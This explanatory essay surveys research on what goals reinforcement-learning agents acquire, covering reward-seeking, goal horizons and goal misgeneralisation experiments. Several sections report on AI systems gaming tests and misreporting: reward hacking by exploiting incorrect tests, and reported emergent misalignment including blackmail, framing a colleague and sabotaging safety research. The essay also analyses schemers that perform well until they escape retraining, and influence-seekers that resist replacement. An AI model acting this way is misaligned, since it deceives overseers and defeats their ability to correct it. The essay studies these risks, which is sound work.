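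Some reinforcement learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. One is value iteration, which passes values backwards from state to state much as temporal-difference learning does. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, value iteration would pass its value back, step by step, until the agent's policy was to travel there and take it. Turner replies that these guarantees don't apply to an agent in the real world, which can't try everything and gets no update from a drug it has never taken.

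In the discussion below the essay, alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. This argument requires that the most rewarded action sometimes differ from the one that best completes the task, but Lukas Finnveden suggested that small differences may always exist. For example, if the camera that counts the stamp agent's purchases often misses pale stamps, an agent that cares about the count will avoid them and receive slightly more reward than an agent that cares about stamps.

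Steve Byrnes replied that training won't necessarily produce the policy that gets slightly more reward, because other features of training can favour one that gets slightly less. Byrnes also pointed out that completing the task and getting reward may go together in the first few examples an agent sees, so the agent could come to want either or both.

These objections don't undermine the distinction between an agent's goal and its training objective. The prediction about what real agents will want is less secure, and Turner has since given up one argument for it. The original essay assumed that an agent learns about reward only after it has formed other goals, as people do. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization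 target*, Turner therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still thinks reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He also distinguishes wanting reward from finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers, which a system can do without caring about its reward.

None of this settles how far ahead the agent looks. Whether it wants stamps or reward, it might care only about how much it gets by tonight, or about how much it will ever get.

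### Do goals have time limits by default?

Carlsmith (2023) gives arguments on both sides in *Scheming AIs*. The relevant boundary is the incentivised episode, the span over which training penalises a model for failing to optimise. One argument for goals that reach beyond it is that goals have no time limit by default, so developers would have to do extra work to add one. Suppose a model gets five minutes for each mathematics problem. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal for it to learn. That goal doesn't mention the five minutes, so it might still be satisfied if someone solves the problem after the model's time is up.

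An episode is a stretch of calendar time, but an agent may measure time differently. During training, it might learn that it has 100 clicks, or a certain number of simulation steps, to finish a task. If it later works in the real world, where a user may take a week to reply, 100 clicks could cover months. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely.

But a goal without a time limit can still be short-range. A model may aim to give an honest answer and have no goal about what the answer leads to. Likewise, a stamp agent's goal might be only to make each bid a good one. That goal has no deadline, but the agent wouldn't give up anything today for a benefit next year. The argument from missing time limits therefore applies mainly to goals about outcomes in the world.

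The main counter-argument is that training penalises attention to anything past the episode whenever that attention reduces reward. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics model using its five minutes to write an impassioned letter to the world, because it calculates that the letter makes a solution within the next century more likely. The model doesn't produce a solution in the time allowed, so training makes such letters less likely.

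The strength of this pressure depends on how often the conflict arises. Suppose the stamp agent usually gets seven stamps a day, and on one day in a hundred a dealer offers it fifty stamps next year for one today. An agent that wants the largest possible album accepts and gets six stamps that day, so it averages 6.99 stamps a day, while an agent that refuses averages 7. If no dealer makes such an offer during training, both average 7 and training does not penalise the long-range goal. Even if dealers do make the offer, training may teach the agent only to refuse dealers, without changing what it wants for next year.

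So the penalty is a reason to expect fewer long-range goals in agents trained on single days when training often forces a choice between now and later, but it doesn't show that these agents must lack such goals. The argument from missing time limits doesn't prove that agents must develop them either, because it shows only that nothing in the task rules them out.

Some policy-gradient methods may also favour giving up reward today to benefit later days. Carlsmith considers a game much like the one Krueger and colleagues used, in which each day an agent can either take 1 reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If the previous day's agent gave, today's agent gets 11 for taking and 10 for giving. Otherwise it gets 1 for taking and 0 for giving. Taking always earns 1 more that day, so agents trained with simple policy-gradient methods learn to take. But many methods strengthen an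 action in proportion to how far the reward exceeds the agent's estimate. If the agent estimates that the previous agent was equally likely to have given or taken, its expected reward for giving is 5. When it gives and receives 10, the update strengthens giving. This happens more often to agents that usually give, because the previous day's agent is more likely to have given too. Carlsmith is unsure whether the effect would last and recommends checking each training method in detail.

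Lengthening training episodes from five minutes to a month doesn't change the basic argument, because training still can't penalise a model for ignoring what happens in the following year. Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely. A model that has practised predicting consequences a month away has more of the knowledge and habits of attention it would need for a longer-range goal.

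Developers may also want goals that outlast the episode. They train a model on short conversations, but they want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. A company might similarly reward a model each day for decisions that look good for next year's profit. If the people judging these decisions are skilled enough, the model may do best by actually aiming for next year's profit. But judges who must guess at distant results will find it hard to tell which long-range goal they are encouraging.

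### When an agent knows that it is in training

An agent that understands its training can refuse the dealer's offer even though it still wants the fifty stamps. If accepting would lead training to change its goal, refusing may get it more stamps in the long run. A *schemer* is a system that performs well in training as a means to a goal it would pursue later.

A model might develop a long-range goal before it works out that performing well in training would serve that goal. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins develops the goal of getting gold coins over all time before it learns that training exists. It then realises that it can get more coins by performing well until nobody can modify it. Or a scientific model might already understand its training when it develops a general goal of understanding the universe, and only later see that good performance would serve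 that goal.

Alternatively, training might produce a long-term goal because that goal leads to scheming. Training could correct the agent that wants only triangular stamps in the short term by making it value all stamps. It could also make the agent want triangular stamps over the long term, which would give an agent that understood its situation a reason to collect every shape during training.

Training changes a network in small steps, and each step normally has to improve the reward. Making the agent care about two days instead of one probably won't lead it to scheme, because it will still be in training on the second day. Carlsmith compares instilling a long-term goal this way to trying to turn someone who mainly wants to spend time with family into someone devoted to the distant future, by slightly adjusting the connections between their brain cells. The change might require new beliefs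 and habits of attention as well as a new goal.

It would be rash to rule out a change from bounded goals to goals that reach beyond the task, since people once wrongly thought that eyes could not have evolved through small improvements. There may also be an easier path if one weak drive among many already leads the agent to perform well for strategic reasons, because training can strengthen that drive a little at a time.

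Scheming also has to be worthwhile. In the usual account, performing well protects the agent's goal, and the agent later has enough freedom to make up for anything it gives up now. Carlsmith doubts both assumptions. Once the triangle-lover collects every shape, its preference for triangles no longer affects what it does in training, so later updates could replace that preference with one for blue stamps without changing the reward. An agent that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme.

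### Imitation and other routes

A stamp agent built from a language model would have learned to predict human writing before its first reward. People write about saving for retirement and planting trees for their grandchildren, so a model that predicts their words well has to reproduce some long-range reasoning. A model that simulates far-sighted people may adopt their concern for the future. *Non-myopia stories* lists this among several ways a model with short-range training could become far-sighted.

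*Non-myopia stories* gives another example, similar to population-based training, in which copies of the 50 best stamp collectors replace the 50 worst every 50 days. It says this selects for models that maximise stamps over all days. A commenter disagrees, and expects agents that repeat the kinds of behaviour that brought in stamps in the past. Those behaviours might bring in stamps only after many days, but the agent need not choose them by predicting their results. The devaluation experiments drew the same distinction between a habit and a goal.

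The post also mentions trade between AI models, including *acausal* trade, in which agents cooperate without communicating because each expects the other to reason in the same way. Monday's stamp agent, which cares only about Monday, might leave money for Tuesday's agent because it assumes Sunday's agent did the same for it. This would look like patience, but no day's agent would care about the next day's stamps for their own sake. Acausal trade is the most speculative of these routes, since it requires agents to reason about each other in some detail.

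### The behavioural selection model

The *behavioural selection model* puts these possibilities in a common framework. It treats an agent as a collection of computations that affect its actions, and asks which of them would lead to behaviour that increases their own influence. For the stamp agent, we can draw the main causes and effects as a chain:

bids → stamps counted tonight → reward → influence on later behaviour → album in a century

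In simple reinforcement learning, a computation gains influence by contributing to actions that earn high reward. We can therefore ask how an agent would behave in training if it wanted something at a given point on the chain. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 refinement of the model by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three broad families of motivation that could each lead to nearly the best possible performance.

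*Fitness-seekers* want reward, influence on later behaviour, or a close cause of that influence. They do well because training selects for what they want, or for something very close to it. Schemers want something further along the causal chain, such as the album in a century. They need to keep their influence to get it, so they also pursue reward. The third family, called *kludges* in the model, consists of mixtures of narrower motivations. A stamp agent of this kind might like cheap listings, avoid sellers with bad reviews and write to collectors on Mondays. If training days don't vary much, the right mixture of such tendencies can earn as much reward as any plan.

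An agent that wants something associated with reward won't always do well in training. Suppose the evening's number also appears on a display, and the agent wants the display to show a high number. It will do well as long as it has to collect stamps to raise the displayed number. If it discovers how to change the display without changing the reward used in training, it will spend time on the display and earn less reward. Its success in training therefore depends on what it can do as well as what it wants.

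The same reasoning can count against the goal that developers intended. If the camera misses pale stamps, an agent that tries to collect stamps gets less reward than one that tries to maximise what the camera records. Mixtures of narrow tendencies have a different weakness. When a new kind of market appears, an agent may know what would be rewarded but have no narrow tendency that leads it to act on that knowledge. Training then strengthens any broader motivation that does, such as wanting reward.

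Fitness-seekers can differ greatly in how far ahead they look. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the reward for its current episode, which is the set of actions that share one reward. If the stamp agent gets one reward for its purchases and another for an evening report on forgeries, the two tasks are separate episodes, so while writing the report it would expose forgeries it had bought that morning. But if it regards a whole year of work as one episode, its goal extends over the year. Redwood Research considers the size of the episode, as the agent understands it, a key question in judging how dangerous such a system would be.

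An agent could also want the highest possible return on its present action alone. If the day's only reward comes in the evening and there is no discounting, this agent behaves exactly like one that wants the day's reward. The two agents can behave differently if training gives different actions slightly different incentives.

A third possibility is an *influence-seeker*, which wants to shape what the system does once developers put it to use. It would give up reward to avoid replacement. Redwood Research describes a test in which developers honestly offer an agent control over its own reward in an isolated computer. If a reward-seeker believed the offer, it would set its reward to the maximum, even if developers would not use it afterwards, whereas an influence-seeker would decline. If developers keep rejecting agents that accept such offers, they may select for influence-seekers or schemers.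 This would also lengthen the feedback horizon, as the monthly deletion of agents with thin albums did.

### What could break the tie?

Suppose we observe that an agent has earned high reward for a thousand days, and we want to know what its goal is. Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | high reward) ∝ P(high reward | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how readily this kind of training would produce a network with that goal, leaving reward aside. If a schemer and a fitness-seeker would both have earned the same reward on all thousand days, the middle term is the same for both. If the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of the fitness-seeker before we saw the rewards, they are still 3 to 1 afterwards. More days of the same kind wouldn't change the odds, nor would scoring the same behaviour differently. The disagreement is therefore about the last term and whether the two agents would perform equally well.

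Counting arguments start from the number of possible goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* states the general principle that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. An agent that wants the day's reward has a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could want stamps, staples or happiness over all time, and any of these goals could lead it to perform well. If training picked at random among all goals that earn high reward, it would usually pick a schemer.

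But training doesn't select goals at random. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal that performs well. If each training step could halve the number of goals still in contention, 100 extra steps would cancel this advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. We also don't know that every goal is equally likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't predict where Bob will eat without knowing which food he prefers. Carlsmith keeps only a weaker version of the argument: because many goals would lead to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a good reason against it.

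*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also rejects this version, by comparing it with overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network could overfit in a vast number of ways and still score well in training, yet successful networks generalise. The comparison is a good reason to distrust counting by itself, but it is weaker evidence about schemers in particular. Researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples, and have spent decades choosing methods that avoid it, whereas a schemer would be trying to pass the tests.

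Training may also favour simple goals, either directly or because they leave more of the network free for other work, and schemers have a wider range of simple goals to choose from. Carlsmith estimates how much a simpler goal could save in a network with a trillion parameters. If the network uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average, or 0.0001% of the network. The true saving is probably much smaller, because a schemer must still understand the intended goal to satisfy it. It can save only on the parameters that turn a concept into a goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a 50-bit label could identify any of them, which might take only 50 parameters.

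Scheming also takes time. The agent has to work out that good performance serves its long-range goal, and keep checking whether it is time to stop performing well. Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to perform well takes ten of them, the schemer has 0.1% less sequential computation for the task. As a percentage, that is a thousand times the largest estimated saving in parameters from a simpler goal. Steps and parameters are not interchangeable, though, and a network could avoid much of the delay by remembering its earlier decision or by reasoning about it alongside the task. These estimates make it hard to argue for scheming on the basis of simplicity, but they don't rule scheming out.

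Redwood Research adds that a schemer needs some circuitry for abandoning reward when reward no longer serves its goal. If that never happens in training, the circuitry is useless there and may atrophy, leaving an agent that simply wants reward or influence. Pressure for speed could favour mixtures of narrow motivations over both kinds of agent, because recognising a cheap listing takes less computation than reasoning about what will be rewarded.

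The human writing a language model is trained on strongly affects which goals it could learn. This text could favour far-sighted goals, because the model learns to imitate people, or it could favour the intended goal if it clearly describes how the model should behave. Reinforcement learning may then leave much of this influence in place, since it can't strengthen a behaviour the model never tries, even one that would earn high reward. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly current models show any of these tendencies.

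The assumption of equal performance can also be wrong. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and takes the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work itself. They may be equally intelligent and strong, but Bob will probably handle the animals less efficiently because the work distresses him. If an AI's skills and values are mixed in a similar way, an agent that performs a task only as a means to something else may do it slightly worse and get less reward, so training would select against it.

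Carlsmith estimated the overall chance of scheming at about 25%, given standard training on varied, long real-world tasks and a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than humans. This is a personal judgement, and the arguments behind it give little basis for a precise figure.

### Goals that change on reflection

Critics of the behavioural selection model object that it leaves out reflection. A capable agent may think about its own motives and revise them, and the revised goals may differ from those that training selected. The stamp agent might begin with a jumble of tendencies involving stamps and prices, then conclude that it really wants the largest album possible.

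Redwood Research accepts that fitness-seeking may not survive this process. An agent might mostly want today's reward but also care slightly about the distant future. Only its concern for the future gives it much reason to shape what it will want later, so that concern may gradually come to dominate. "Reward" is also a poor guide in situations far from training. For example, an agent that wants high reward may have no clear idea what to want once it controls the reward itself.

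Human experience gives only limited support to this prediction. Some people came to care about the very distant future by reflecting on moral philosophy. But Carlsmith points out that many people have little interest in organising their goals this way, and that many who do reflect still choose to focus on the near future. He also suspects that researchers who care about the very long term may too readily assume that any rational agent would come to agree with them.

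### When the evening reward stops

Suppose the designer deploys the stamp agent, stops the evening reward and makes no further updates. The table shows how we would expect an agent with each motivation to behave on an ordinary day, and when a trustworthy dealer offers fifty stamps next year in exchange for one today.

| What the agent has learned | Ordinary day | Dealer's offer |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture of narrow tendencies | Carries on as before | Depends on which tendency the offer triggers |
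| To want stamps by tonight | Carries on as before | Refuses |
| To want the day's reward, and to act as if it may still be in training | Carries on as before | Refuses |
| To want the day's reward, but only when it believes a reward is coming | Follows its other motives | Follows its other motives |
| To want influence on the system's behaviour | Works well enough to stay in use | Does whatever will keep it in use |
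| To want the largest album of all time, and to perform well until it is safe to stop | Carries on until it thinks nobody will retrain it | Accepts once it feels safe |

If Turner is right that reward mainly builds up ways of collecting stamps, the agent should keep collecting them and not try to restart the reward. But a reward-seeker might do the same. Redwood Research suggests that some reward-seekers would act as though they were in training no matter how strong the evidence that they weren't, because agents that stopped whenever they thought training was over would sometimes stop too early and lose reward.

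An influence-seeker may change more slowly. Once it is in use and its position is secure, it has little more influence to gain in the near term. Any slight interest it has in longer-range influence could then matter more, and its goal horizon could lengthen without further training.

We therefore learn little about the agent's goal from its behaviour on an ordinary day, even after the reward has stopped. We learn more from its response to the dealer's offer, but mainly if it accepts. If it refuses, it may not care about next year, or it may care a great deal and suspect that the offer is a test.

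## What do trained agents pursue when conditions change?

Researchers have run simpler tests than the dealer's offer on real agents. They train an agent in an environment where several goals would earn the same reward, then change the environment so that those goals lead to different behaviour, and see what the agent does without further training.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the starting situation *goal-environment ambiguity*. Two goals are ambiguous in this sense if we can't tell them apart from an agent's behaviour in training but could in other situations. The same problem affects training on people's judgements. Suppose a judge marks an AI's answers and never makes a mistake during training. The AI may learn to give true answers or to predict what the judge will mark as true. We would see the difference only on a question the judge gets wrong.

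Some agents stop doing anything sensible under new conditions. A stamp agent might click at random when an auction site changes its layout. An agent can also stay skilful but pursue something its designers didn't intend, such as bargains on a site that has switched from stamps to postcards. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

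### Coins, keys and partners

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation and defined it formally, using the comparison between agents and devices from Orseau and colleagues. Under this definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis.

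Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a small grid. One policy kept walking to the square where the goal had been during training. The negative log probability of its path was 14.1 under the agent hypotheses and 30 under the device hypotheses, so it counts as goal-directed under the definition. Another policy had memorised a single path and moved at random everywhere else. It scored 72 under the agent hypotheses and 69 under the device hypotheses, which makes it about 93% likely to be a device. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in their main experiments the researchers looked for a plausible goal that would explain the agent's behaviour.

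In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, even though the reward had been correct throughout training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

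Another of their experiments used a maze with keys and chests. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

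The agent kept collecting keys even when they brought no extra reward. Apparently it had come to pursue keys as a new goal, but the collecting could also have been a habit, like an overtrained rat's lever-pressing. The experiment didn't include a test to tell the two apart.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation more broadly, without requiring reinforcement learning or any goal inside the network. It treats behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system does the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting has the abilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal.

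In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at first. During training, it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, was penalised repeatedly, and did worse than if it had moved at random. It could observe its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to change course. This is evidence against the idea that it chose its moves to get reward.

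### Rankings learned in a maze

Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict what it will pursue.

The agents moved around 8-by-8 mazes, with a new maze for every episode. An agent got a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The episode ended when the agent reached the object or after 200 steps.

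Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) gave 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made copies of these agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

The test mazes contained two objects, but these agents had only seen one at a time. Brown and Young also added the colour green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

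They summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score V, using the Elo system that rates chess players. The predicted probability that an agent goes to A instead of B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object that leads by 200 points should therefore win about 76% of the time, and one that leads by 400 points about 91%. Scores like these work only if an agent's choices fit a single ranking, unlike those of the collector who paid to trade stamps in a circle.

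To test whether the agents' choices fit a ranking, Brown and Young calculated scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object each agent would reach more often in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This average covers 298 agents, including 190 from a later part of the study, many of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes pairs where the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points. The figure measures how well a ranking describes an agent's choices, not how often the agent reached the object that its training had rewarded. The result is still striking, since training on one object at a time doesn't require any particular ranking of the others.

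Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more than shape in a different maze. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent learns to pursue can evidently depend on details of the images and the network that have nothing to do with the reward.

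Early preferences also survived later training. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had brought any reward in the second stage. Agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern on average.

When the two training objects shared a feature, the earlier preference also limited what the agent learned next. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Animal learning has a similar effect called *blocking*. A rat that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that is later added to the light.

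### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of an agent's network with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

Let φ be a list of ones and zeros that records which features an object has, and let w be the list of ten numbers. The value of the object to the agent is

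v = φ · Sw

where S is a table that sets how easily the agent learns about each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The model predicts that, with only this object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). Simulated training changes w to increase

p + τh(p)

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the choice. The entropy is highest when p is ½, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The fixed number τ sets the strength of this effect. The derivative of this expression with respect to p is 1 − τv, so training raises the object's value until v = 1/τ and then stops.

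Suppose 1/τ is 2, all values start at zero, and the agent learns about every feature equally easily and never confuses one with another. An object's value is then the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training divides any increase equally between the two. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, because it is red, so training on red crosses adds only 1 more, half to red and half to cross. The table shows the final values after this and three other training histories.

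| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Even this simplified version reproduces the main findings. The values of blue and diamond persist through training on red crosses because nothing in that training lowers them. Earlier training on red diamonds halves what the agent learns about crosses. Reversing the order of training changes the result when the objects share a feature, as it did for the real agents.

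The full model has 57 adjustable settings, which Brown and Young fitted once for all 298 agents. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and observed probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. The model's error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. No method that adds up separate values for colour and shape could have scored below 0.125. A version of the model that used only the last stage of training did much worse, at 0.204, but one that used both stages without their order scored 0.153. So an agent's earlier training matters a good deal, but the order of the stages usually adds little.

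Brown and Young also fitted the model only to one-stage agents and used it to predict the behaviour of two-stage agents. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating the outcomes as equally likely. This is good evidence that the agents' preferences follow a pattern and don't just reflect chance. However, the study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random starting point for each agent. It is also unclear whether such a simple model would work for goals that don't divide neatly into features.

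### Does a consistent choice reveal a goal?

Latent policy gradients suggest that training has made the agent move towards certain colours and shapes, which could explain the ranking without assuming that it lists what the agent wants. An attraction to red things and an attraction to crosses would together produce consistent choices, even if the agent never considered what would happen when it reached them.

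The agents found their way through mazes they had never seen, so they could reach the same kind of object by different routes rather than only approach whatever was nearest. Nagel treated this plasticity as a sign of a goal. But the network picked each move from the current image alone, and the experiment doesn't show whether it predicted where the move would lead.

An equivalent of the devaluation test would give an agent information that red crosses had become harmful, then check whether it avoided them in the maze without retraining. That would be hard to do with these agents because they had no memory to store the information in.

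Another reason for caution is that different parts of an agent can suggest different goals. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had two trained parts, an *actor* that chose actions and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had been trying to reach what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it went straight through all 114 times. The actor's choices suggest the goal of moving right, while the critic's estimates suggest the goal of reaching the wall, and the designers had intended neither goal.

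Even if we accept the maze ranking as a list of goals, we can learn from it only which objects an agent prefers, not how long it would wait for them. Every episode ended within 200 steps, in both training and testing. The discount factor was 0.95, so training gave a reward 20 steps away about 36% of its full weight and one 100 steps away less than 1%. No test required an agent to give up one object for several later ones. The results therefore don't show whether the agents' goals extend beyond the episode.

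### When reward hacking spreads

Unlike the maze networks, which began with random parameters, a language model begins reinforcement learning after training on a vast amount of human writing. Narrow training can affect its behaviour far outside the training tasks. Some of the clearest evidence concerns *reward hacking*, exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task properly.

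In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave language models at Anthropic information about exploitable flaws in coding tasks, then trained them on those tasks by reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the flaws. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and pretend to share the aims of their training. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

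Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could generally pass only by exploiting the tests. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, eight of which came from an automated auditor that put the model through 101 scenarios. The ninth counted how often the model took an opportunity to blackmail someone, or otherwise acted or reasoned harmfully, when a new system was about to monitor it. The tenth counted how often the model framed a colleague so that its own trading programme would expand.

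Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. The five runs without any countermeasure ended with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repairing the flaws in the training tasks kept misalignment low, as did *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Models trained with this prompting still exploited the tests, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to. The effect of training therefore depended on whether the model had been told that hacking was acceptable, as well as on which actions earned reward.

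Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model this favourable view of hacking in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, even when someone argued against it. But after reinforcement learning, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of any model not trained on the documents. Some misalignment appeared before reinforcement learning began, mainly in the monitoring scenario.

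Documents did shape later learning when they introduced a new idea. In another experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same training in hacking, the model reasoned this way about morality much more often. Jose and Stastny think the original model already associated hacking with bad behaviour, and that their documents were too weak to break the association. The maze agents also carried earlier preferences into later training, although a language model's associations are far more complicated than a preference for red.

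Reward hacking doesn't always lead to wider misalignment. Some openly available models have become frequent reward hackers with almost no wider misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a reward-hacking version of OpenAI's o3-mini sabotaged oversight more than a comparison model did, but that GPT-4o stayed at 0% on the main measure of misalignment after training on examples of hacking. Inoculation prompting has also had mixed results. Jose and Stastny note that the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from it in a replication.

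A score of 0% can also mean that the test was too unlike the training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to train GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary conversations and computer code with hidden security flaws. Models trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for answers formatted like code, even a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

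The researchers found the same problem with other countermeasures. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could still give misaligned answers when a question contained cues from the code. After inoculation prompting, prompts similar to the one used in training could bring the bad behaviour back, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers or including its reasoning generally reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. Tests of what a model has learned therefore need to include conditions that resemble its training as well as unfamiliar ones.

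These experiments are strong evidence that narrow feedback doesn't always keep behaviour narrow, but weaker evidence about lasting goals. A model that frames a colleague so that its programme will expand may be planning for its own future, or it may be playing a scheming machine it knows from fiction and have no interest in the programme once the scenario ends. None of the tests measured how much the model would give up now for a later benefit.

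### An experiment on horizons

Researchers could test whether the feedback horizon affects the goal horizon by training three groups of otherwise identical maze agents, with episodes of 25 steps for one group, 100 for another and 400 for the third. Every agent would then be tested in much longer episodes, where it could take one object now or give it up and wait at a door that later opens onto three objects. The longest delay for which an agent usually waits would be an estimate of its goal horizon.

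The training objective gives a prediction to compare with the results. Ignoring any penalty for time, three objects after a delay of d steps are worth more than one now if

3 × γᵈ > 1

With γ = 0.95, waiting is the better choice under the training objective for delays of up to 21 steps, so an agent that had adopted that objective as its goal would wait up to 21 steps and no longer. If an agent trained on 25-step episodes reliably waited for 300 steps, it would be a candidate counterexample to the claim that local feedback prevents long-range goals. The claim that outcome-based learning must produce long-range goals would be weakened by an agent that trained on 400-step episodes with little discounting and performed well, but still did not wait.

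The researchers would need to rule out several other explanations. An agent might refuse to wait because it doesn't understand the door, so they should first check that it can use the door when the delay is short. An agent might also wait out of habit, so they should change the route to the three objects, or let the agent see that the door now leads nowhere, and check whether its choice changes. They would have to train several agents in each group from different random starting points. They also couldn't use long-run results to choose which agents to keep, since that would lengthen the feedback horizon.

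None of the experiments above did all this, but Shah and colleagues did vary the length of training episodes. Their agents collected apples for reward and lost reward when monsters caught them. They could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into them. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, one on 100 and one on 200, then tested all three for 200 steps. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and it got fewer apples. The other two behaved almost identically.

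Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the first agent had rarely seen a world without them and hadn't learned that shields were then useless. Changing the episode length had changed what the agent experienced as well as how far ahead its feedback reached, so the result doesn't establish that short episodes made it short-sighted. Starting some of the short episodes after the monsters had gone would separate the two effects. The test also never offered a choice between an apple now and more apples later, so it doesn't measure how far ahead any of the three agents would look.

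## Can a goal be found inside a trained network?

A wrong goal, a mistaken belief and poor planning can all produce the same behaviour. The agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone may have come to want shields. Or it may have wanted only apples and wrongly expected more monsters, or known that the monsters had gone but failed to find a good route to the apples. Even when an agent makes no mistakes, its choices usually fit several goals, as with the four stamp agents that each bring in seven stamps a day.

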